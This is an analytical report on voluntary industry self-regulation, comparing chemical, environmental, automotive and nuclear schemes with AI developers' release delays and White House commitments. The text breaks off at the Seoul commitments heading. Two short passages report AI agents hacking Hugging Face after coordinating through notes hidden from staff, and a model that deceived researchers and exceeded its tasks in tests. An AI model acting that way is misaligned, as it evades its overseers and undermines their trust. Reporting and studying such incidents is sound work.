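In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices, but did not specify how much a company must reduce its pollution. Each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but had never done so.

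That quotation comes from King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the first large test of the programme. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the toxic emissions that US law requires factories to report. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a factory of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

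Companies that joined were dirtier, on average, than others in the same lines of business. Toxic emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That test was weak because few companies joined or left after the first year. The study therefore found no evidence that the programme reduced pollution, but it doesn't firmly establish that it did harm.

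Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for selection by using the characteristics of a company's other plants. In the version of their study published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. King and Lenox had already suggested that membership could have this effect by reassuring regulators and campaigners, which gives a company less reason to make an effort.

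The programme's record on accidents looks better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), the same two economists studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a fall of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both results favour the programme, but its true effect is very uncertain. The programme may have done better on accidents than on pollution because an explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, which gives managers good reason to follow safety advice, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

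The trade association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents. Certification may have had effects too small for these studies to detect. But auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, not how much it emitted, so a company could pass with high emissions.

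The American Chemistry Council still presents the programme as a success. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that outside auditors examine nearly 1,200 facilities and that members' hazardous air pollution has fallen by 6% since 2017. Without figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much of that fall the programme caused.

### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The 33/50 programme was named after its national goal of cutting releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, measured from 1988. Companies that joined set their own targets and received certificates and good publicity. They faced no penalty for dropping out or missing their targets. National releases had halved by 1994, a year early.

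EPA (1999) published totals for companies that joined and those that did not. The yearly rates in this table are calculated from those totals.

| | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,294 | 8,873 |
| Total fall in releases, 1988 to 1995 | 64% | 40% |
| Average yearly fall before the programme, 1988 to 1990 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Average yearly fall during the programme, 1990 to 1995 | 14.6% | 8.5% |

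Participants cut far more in total, but they were already well ahead before the programme existed. Once it began, both groups cut faster, and non-participants sped up slightly more. That would make sense if many companies joined because they were already cutting, since the 1988 starting point let them count earlier reductions. The comparison is rough because participants may have made their easiest cuts first and might have slowed down without the programme.

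GAO, Congress's audit office, reached a similar view while the programme was still running. Its *Toxic Substances* (1994) found that about 40% of the reductions up to 1992 had happened before the programme started, and that non-participants had made about 26% of the reductions. An international treaty was also forcing companies to phase out some of the targeted chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer. But the treaty cannot explain the whole decline, because releases of the other targeted chemicals also fell by half.

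Of the 779 participants whose pledges the EPA could measure, 593 met or exceeded them. The EPA could do no more than withhold praise from the other 186, which had cut their releases by only 14% since 1988 and had increased them slightly since 1990.

Economists still disagree about how much the programme achieved. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* *Effective?*, studied 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 companies that had joined. Some of these facilities had made their own commitments and others had not, and the commitments made no difference to emissions. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that releases fell significantly faster at participating facilities than at others. (The two Khannas are different economists.)

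The studies may disagree partly because they used different comparisons. Vidovic and Khanna compared facilities under the same owners, so if a company's pledge led it to clean up all its plants, their method would miss the benefit. A comparison that includes companies outside the programme can detect that benefit, but researchers must then address the selection problem again. The programme may also have changed how companies worked. *Inducing pollution prevention adoption* found participants 38% more likely than non-participants to adopt practices that prevent pollution at its source.

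All these researchers relied on a law that made companies report their emissions whether or not they joined a voluntary program. The publicity from those reports may itself have encouraged companies to cut emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI is currently one of those industries, because no comparable register records what signatories and non-signatories do with their models.

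### The carmakers' promise

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same figure by 2009. According to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005), the carmakers made these promises to avoid EU legislation. The target applied to each association's average, so no carmaker had a limit of its own, and a company that sold heavy cars could hope others would do more.

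None of the three associations met its target. By 2003 the average new car emitted almost 12% less than in 1995, but the decline then slowed. The average for all new cars in the EU was 153.6 grams in 2008 and 145.7 in 2009, according to DieselNet, a website about engine emissions.

Average emissions fell by about 6 grams between 2002 and 2006, when the voluntary agreement was the main policy, and by almost 16 grams in the next three years, after the Commission had announced plans for binding limits. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, reports that carmakers introduced fuel-saving technology partly in response to the coming law. High oil prices and new car taxes also encouraged them, and the recession of 2008 and 2009 reduced car sales.

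The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) replaced the promise with a binding target of 130 grams. Each manufacturer had its own limit, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and had to pay for every gram above it. The rule covered 65% of a manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015.

Carmakers met this target early. The average was about 127 grams in 2013 and about 120 in 2015. It then rose slightly until 2019, before falling by about 12% in 2020, when a limit of 95 grams took effect. Subsidies for electric cars also contributed to that fall. These figures come from laboratory tests, and emissions on the road fell by less because the gap between tests and ordinary driving widened. Still, carmakers made large cuts when a legal deadline was close and did little in between.

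### Inspection by peers in nuclear power

Supporters of self-regulation often point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects each member's plant with teams that include staff from other plants. Between visits it monitors performance data, and when it finds a serious enough gap it writes an "area for improvement", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

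The industry's performance improved greatly. According to figures from INPO's then head, James Ellis, in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, a typical American reactor went from producing 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s to around 91%, and automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year to none. These figures don't isolate INPO's effect, because every American company with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare, and the government also tightened its rules after the accident.

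INPO has no legal authority, as GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) points out, but it can put pressure on companies. According to a presentation published by CSIS, INPO can take its concerns to a company's board, and its pressure can lead to a change of executives or a shutdown. A plant's rating also affects what the company pays for insurance. Some members resisted during the first five years, and senior executives responded, after a review, by giving INPO more authority.

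Federal law gives the companies another reason to inspect one another. After a serious accident at one plant, the owners of all the others must help pay for the damage. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, argues that this made the owners one another's insurers, and that a company outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

INPO also operates alongside a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that INPO twice shared its assessment of a plant with the agency, and that in one case the agency ordered a shutdown. They quote a description of the agency as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and credit the agency with discouraging companies from neglecting their commitments. INPO usually keeps its reports confidential. That may make plant staff more candid, but the public has to trust that INPO will speak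 up when a company refuses to improve.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reports that its co-chairman, William Reilly, wanted any such body to supplement strong federal regulation.

In a presentation on whether the model would transfer, Ellis listed several of the nuclear industry's advantages. One accident had changed the whole industry. The companies served different regions and competed little, used essentially identical technology and had few secrets to protect. AI developers compete fiercely, guard their methods closely and do not have to pay for one another's accidents. Even the nuclear industry may find it harder to stay united. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman* reports that several nuclear start-ups are balking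 at joining.

### The threat of regulation

King later wrote about self-regulation more generally in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, concluding that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. Economists had already worked out how such a threat could produce a voluntary agreement. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), published in a journal in 1998, contains an early model.

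Suppose a proposed law would cost a firm 100 and has a 30% chance of passing. If the firm does nothing, its expected cost is 30. Even a firm that doesn't care about the environment therefore gains by accepting any voluntary scheme that costs less than 30, provided the scheme makes the government drop the law.

The government may gain too. Suppose the law would make the firm cut pollution by 50 tonnes at a cost of 2 per tonne, but the firm could make cuts for 1.5 per tonne using its own methods. If the law has a 30% chance of passing, waiting for it would bring an expected cut of 15 tonnes and cost the firm an expected 30. The firm would therefore agree to cut up to 20 tonnes, which would also cost it 30. Any agreement between 15 and 20 tonnes would leave both sides better off than waiting, and the exact figure depends on who has more bargaining power.

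| Chance that the law passes | Most the firm will spend on a scheme | Expected cut from waiting for the law | Largest cut the firm will promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 30 tonnes | 40 tonnes |
| 30% | 30 | 15 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| 10% | 10 | 5 tonnes | 6.7 tonnes |

A weaker threat therefore produces a weaker commitment, even though the pollution is just as harmful. For the same reason, an AI company might offer less when legislation looks unlikely, even if its view of the dangers has not changed. In this example, all the voluntary cuts are also smaller than the 50 tonnes the law would have achieved.

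The threat of legislation must also remain credible after firms sign the agreement. If the government would struggle to revive the law later, a firm can sign, get the benefit and do little. If the threat applies to a whole industry, each firm may also hope that the others will do enough to satisfy the government.

Companies can also lobby to change the chance of legislation, a possibility that *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) takes into account. If lobbying lowers the chance from 30% to 10% in the example above, the most that the firm would spend on a scheme falls by 20. A company might therefore spend up to 20 on lobbying against a law while offering a voluntary commitment to replace it.

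The theory also suggests that studies comparing a scheme's members with non-members could miss the effect of a threatened law. If non-members fear the same law, they may clean up too, and the two groups would then look alike.

### Do voluntary schemes delay better laws?

Critics worry that a government may accept a weak promise in place of a law it could have passed. Böhringer and Rutherford report that campaigns for voluntary agreements on global warming led several rich countries to suspend plans for carbon taxes and other rules. Other critics think some schemes are meant to delay regulation. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite research by Michael Givel, who used confidential documents from the chemical industry to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort meant to stave off regulation.

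Hansen (1997) used economic models to show that a voluntary agreement can leave society worse off than no agreement, and can cost companies more than the law would have. Officials usually negotiate these agreements with an industry, and the legislature may have little say. In Hansen's models, giving legislators a veto makes a bad agreement less likely but does not rule one out.

The carmakers' agreement probably did delay binding limits somewhat. The first ones took effect 14 years after the 1998 promise, and carmakers then met them ahead of schedule, which suggests that an earlier law could have worked. But it is far from certain that European governments would have passed one in 1998. The agreement also gave the Commission a numerical target, a deadline and yearly progress reports. By 2006 the carmakers were clearly going to miss the target, and their failure became a reason for the binding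 law. Responsible Care set no numerical pollution target or deadline, so its critics had to wait for economists to find out whether it was working.

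## What happened when AI developers held models back by choice?

AI has no public register like the one that let economists compare chemical plants, so the evidence on voluntary restraint comes mostly from individual decisions. One way to compare these decisions is by the time each one gained. This time runs from the day a developer could have released a model to the day outsiders could get something about as capable, whether through the developer's own later release, a leak or a rival's model. If a developer holds a model back for nine months and a rival publishes an equally good one after six, the decision gained six months.

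The measure is rough because developers rarely say when they would otherwise have released a model, so the count usually starts with an announcement, and because people can disagree about whether two models are equally capable. The time gained by holding a model back also does little good unless someone uses it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower AI progress and added that "we must make wise use of the time we gain".

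Five decisions have fairly clear dates.

| Model | Time gained | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version (OpenAI, 2019) | About 6 months | Two students published a copy |
| LLaMA (Meta, 2023) | 1 week | Someone leaked the weights |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Little or none | Similar Chinese models were already public |
| Claude Mythos (Anthropic, 2026) | Under 10 weeks | Anthropic released a public version with safeguards |
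| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | About 4 weeks | OpenAI released it |

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a sentence or two for several paragraphs in fluent but unreliable prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. It released a paper and the smallest of the model's four versions, but withheld the three larger versions and the training data and code.

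| Version | Public release |
|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | February 2019 |
| 355 million | May 2019 |
| 774 million | August 2019 |
| 1.5 billion | November 2019 |

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get publicity. They also complained that they couldn't check claims about a model they didn't have.

Some other developers cooperated. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced a plan to publish one but dropped it after talking to OpenAI and others. On 22 August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version with 1.5 billion parameters. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000 and argued that many others could do the same, so withholding the model protected nobody,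 while publishing it would help researchers learn to detect machine-written text. This was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one party's decision to act undoes the restraint of the others. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 eleven weeks after the students published their version.

OpenAI used the time fairly well. It gave the larger models to a few universities to study. Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone.

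In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is more likely because GPT-2 was never very dangerous than because the delay helped. The full model has been free to download ever since, and no serious harm from it has come to light. The delay probably prevented little harm, but it showed that a developer could slow a release and study the model in the meantime.

OpenAI did not go back to publishing its main models. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API, which let it control misuse and sell access. From then on it was harder to tell whether OpenAI was holding models back out of caution or for ordinary business reasons.

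### Guidance from the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, met with OpenAI and other researchers to discuss GPT-2 within weeks of the announcement. The discussion grew into a project on publication norms, and in May 2021 the Partnership published a white paper with six recommendations. The Partnership asked researchers to say more in their papers about how others might use their work. It asked heads of research groups to look into these consequences early and praise staff who found them. It also asked conferences and journals to consider the consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

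This advice covered research papers, at a time when the most capable models were turning into products. It gave no test for when to withhold a model, and nobody had to follow it. In October 2023 the Partnership published further guidance, this time on releasing models. It advised developers of the most capable models to begin with staged releases and restricted access, and to consider open publication only once they were confident they could manage the risks.

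### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model in four versions, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Meta wanted researchers without huge budgets to be able to study a strong one, so it offered the weights for non-commercial research and approved applicants one by one. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect.

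Within two weeks, programmers had used the leaked files to run the smallest version on laptops, and a Stanford team with approved access had turned the same version into a chatbot for less than $600. In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. The following month Meta published the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, and allowed most businesses to use it.

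A leak was always likely. If a developer sends weights to 1,000 researchers and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing them on, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Vetting applicants lowers each person's chance, but the overall chance still rises with every new recipient. A developer that wants outside research but cannot accept a leak has to host the model itself.

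### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI published no language model weights between GPT-2 and gpt-oss. Chinese developers helped persuade it to release weights again. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been on the wrong side of history over openness.

OpenAI planned to launch its open model in mid-July 2025. The week before, Altman said the company needed more time to test the model and review "high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, its head of research, explained why open weights needed particular care: "This one can't be deprecated." Both remarks appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks late, in two sizes and under a licence that permits nearly any use.

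The tests measured how good the maliciously trained version could become at biological and cyber tasks. That version still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its high-risk threshold. Outside experts reviewed the methods, and OpenAI adopted some of their suggestions.

The delay did almost nothing to keep the capability from the public. Moonshot, the Chinese company that later made Kimi K3, published the weights of its large Kimi K2 model on the day Altman announced the postponement. But OpenAI was trying to find out whether its own model was safe to publish, which Moonshot's release could not show. If the tests had gone badly, OpenAI could still have withheld the weights.

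Rivals did affect the standard OpenAI applied, though. OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly by how much risk it added beyond existing open models, including Chinese ones. That is reasonable for any single release, but if every developer does it, the least careful one sets the baseline for the rest, and small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic wanted to give the industry time to prepare because the model was so good at finding software flaws, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Willison agreed with the restriction and did not expect such abilities to stay rare for long.

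Under a programme called Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among them. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited roughly 150 more. The public did not get access to the model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did publish a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling.

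The partners used at least some of the time to fix flaws. Build Fast with AI reports that Mozilla's security team used the model to find 271 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and fixed them in version 150. There is no public count of how many of the thousands of other flaws the software makers have fixed.

Anthropic had said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but wanted its users to have models of the same class eventually. By 12 June, when the US government ordered it to cut off foreign users, it had already released Claude Fable 5 to the public, so the restriction had lasted at most 66 days. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) describes this as withholding the model, calling for the industry to slow down, and then releasing the model anyway. Flaws that Project Zero reported took an average of 52 days to fix in 2021. At that rate, a flaw that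 a partner reported in May would typically still have been open when Fable 5 came out.

But counting only those 66 days is too harsh on Anthropic. It kept Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a small group of vetted partners, so the public release did not give every user the full ability to attack software. A rival could have ended that protection. OpenAI announced on 3 September that GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), so Anthropic's lead was over by then, five months after it announced Mythos. Another company may have caught up sooner. Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models overall in July, but that does not mean it matched Mythos at finding flaws.

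Project Glasswing is still the clearest case of a developer giving defenders a head start. This approach suited a danger that defenders could fix, but it also let Anthropic choose whom to protect first, and the first partners included some of the world's richest companies. Governments also took notice, and the June executive order on early access for officials followed.

### OpenAI's Astra models

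OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model. OpenAI's safety framework uses that word for a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

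Another reason for OpenAI to slow down was that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, after months of cooperating through notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had closely monitored only its riskiest work. It then expanded the monitoring and began escalating possible problems automatically. Anthropic did not join the pause. A few days earlier, it had insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

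OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning, and confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. At first only a limited set of organisations could use it, to look for flaws in their own systems. Paying customers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), whereas Anthropic's partners had had weeks. In a few days, organisations can find flaws and fix some urgent ones, but few can repair much. OpenAI also kept the model's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers, which probably protected the public more than the short head start did.

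OpenAI had planned to launch its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, reports that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding the model back. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain said it had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar calls the decision a cancellation, while Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls it a delay.

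Time gained is a poor measure of this decision because OpenAI was worried about what the model would do on its own, whoever was using it, and that worry would still matter after a rival's release. Keeping the model from customers also did not remove the danger inside the company, where the agents that hacked Hugging Face had been running. OpenAI had dealt with that danger separately the week before by pausing the training of its most advanced models.

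OpenAI also gave up less than it appeared to by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month and two more models the week before, so it still had new products to sell. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to show restraint. The safety concerns may still have been real, but these circumstances make the episode weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a delay left it behind its rivals.

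### Meta and the Chinese developers

For years Meta was the best-known American defender of open weights, but it then kept its main Muse models closed. In August 2026 it published Glimmer, a small 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark. On 15 October it published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the larger model can run on two high-end desktop computers.

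Meta still kept its best model, Muse Wonder, to itself. Alexandr Wang, who speaks for Meta on AI, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta's policy is therefore to publish its second-best model. Outsiders cannot tell how far that model falls short of Muse Wonder, because Meta has released no performance figures for Muse Wonder.

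The two open models also have different licence terms. Glimmer's licence permits nearly any use, while Muse Spark Open's "limited commercial terms" let many developers, but not all, use it for free. Such limits protect Meta's income more than the public, because criminals will ignore them.

Meta gave the model extra safety training and said the model had met the company's own thresholds for release. It published the weights and a model card with detailed results on the same day, and promised a full evaluation report "soon". The full report would have been more useful before the release, because Meta cannot recall the model. Meta also reported strong safeguards, but it matters more how dangerous the model is without them.

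A Chinese lead in open models became a reason for both Meta and OpenAI to publish models. Meta claims to have the most capable *US* open-weight model, which does not rule out better ones from other countries, and Kitson describes Chinese developers as dominant in open weights. Wang wants the centre of open AI development to stay in the United States and would be glad to see Chinese developers use Meta's model. Altman had made a similar case for gpt-oss.

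The Chinese developers' releases make it nearly pointless for an American company to hold back a model that is no better than one already free to download. But those releases have not led OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta to publish its best model, because each still sees an advantage in keeping it private. Chinese companies sometimes hold back models too. For example, Alibaba, one of the largest publishers of open weights, has offered some of its strongest Qwen models only as a hosted service.

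### Anthropic's pause in November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic announced several delays, which some news reports confused. Only one concerned public release. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until its misuse classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what a model answers, improved. The classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

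The pause lasts until the classifiers meet a standard, which is better than a fixed waiting period. But Anthropic sets the standard and decides when the classifiers have met it, and the company did not say which launches it had delayed. The pause covers general release, so Anthropic can still give selected partners access first, as it did with Mythos.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company might extend the delay. He argued that six weeks was "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more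 than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic has at least said how it is using the delay. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company had moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Nolan also reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not expect the delay to ruin the company.

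Amodei (2026) hopes that other companies will follow. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls this a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and its rivals adopt it to compete for staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Earlier cases give the idea some support. In 2019 Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted staged releases like OpenAI's, and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-6 Astra resembled what Anthropic had done with Mythos. But Anthropic did not slow down when OpenAI did in August, and Moonshot did not wait for OpenAI's tests in 2025.

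Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable, and calls this an experiment. Amodei also wants the law to make every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model in this way. That is about four to six times as long as Anthropic plans to wait voluntarily.

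## Have AI companies kept their commitments to governments?

When a company voluntarily holds back a model, outsiders often have no agreed standard for judging the decision, but a written promise to a government can provide one. AI companies made the two best-known sets of promises at the White House in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Three of the commitments relate most directly to releasing models.

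The companies promised internal and external "red-teaming", in which people attack a model to find its faults. They also promised to give "significant attention" in this testing to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, models copying themselves, and social harms such as bias. The text sets no minimum amount of testing and specifies no result that would require a company to cancel or delay a release.

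The companies promised to publish a report on every significant new model the commitments covered, describing its limitations, the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. They could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The text sets no deadline for publishing a report.

The companies promised to secure their model weights by limiting access to staff who need it, watching for insider threats and storing the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". This promise covered proprietary and unreleased weights, so a company could still publish its weights whenever it liked.

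The commitments about particular models also covered few models at first, because they applied only to those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. Under a literal reading, a company slightly behind the leader could keep releasing models without having to report on any of them. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

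The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered much the same issues. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not cancel the companies' commitments.

### Scoring 16 companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure compliance by dividing the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the text. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

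The average score was 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
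| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models by red-teaming | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased weights | 17% |

The top figure is inflated because the researchers gave full marks to the eight companies with no models that generate sound or images. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

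The figure for public reporting also combines very uneven results. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published evaluations of severe risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every listed risk, and only they had a standing arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

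One indicator for weight security shows how the scoring worked. The companies had promised to limit access to weights "to those whose job function requires it". A company earned the point only if it said publicly that it restricted access to weights in particular, not just to data or code. OpenAI got the point because it had described a service that controls which employees can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic did not get it because its policy described tools for managing access without saying that they covered weights.

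Anthropic passed the other two indicators for weight security, which gave it 67% on that commitment. Across all eight commitments, it passed 24 of 30 indicators, or 80%. One clearer sentence in its policy would have raised its overall score to match OpenAI's, even if the same people still had access to the weights.

### What the scores leave out

A company could keep a promise and still score zero, because the researchers counted silence as failure. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything about their models. Companies had good reasons to say little about how they protected model weights, since a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. But they did not have to stay completely silent, because at least one company had published enough to pass each security indicator.

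Eleven companies scored zero on model weight security, including Palantir, a software company that does not appear to develop frontier models. Another version of the paper gives Palantir full marks because the commitment hardly applies to it, and this change alone raises the average score from 17% to 23%. Wang and colleagues recommend writing separate commitments for companies with different roles.

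A company can also publish a policy without following it. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct seemed to contradict them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies passed the indicator for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the same US government consortium.

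The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised to publish such reports. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. Economists encountered the same selection problem in the chemical industry.

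The study is therefore better evidence about the commitments' design than about the companies' honesty. Nobody had decided in advance what would count as keeping a promise to "empower" a safety team, and the companies weren't required to report on their progress. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to specify what evidence would be enough to show they were kept, and to require regular public reports. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its commitments and what it had done about each one. The page doesn't prove that Anthropic kept them all, but critics can check the specific actions it lists.

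### The Seoul commitments

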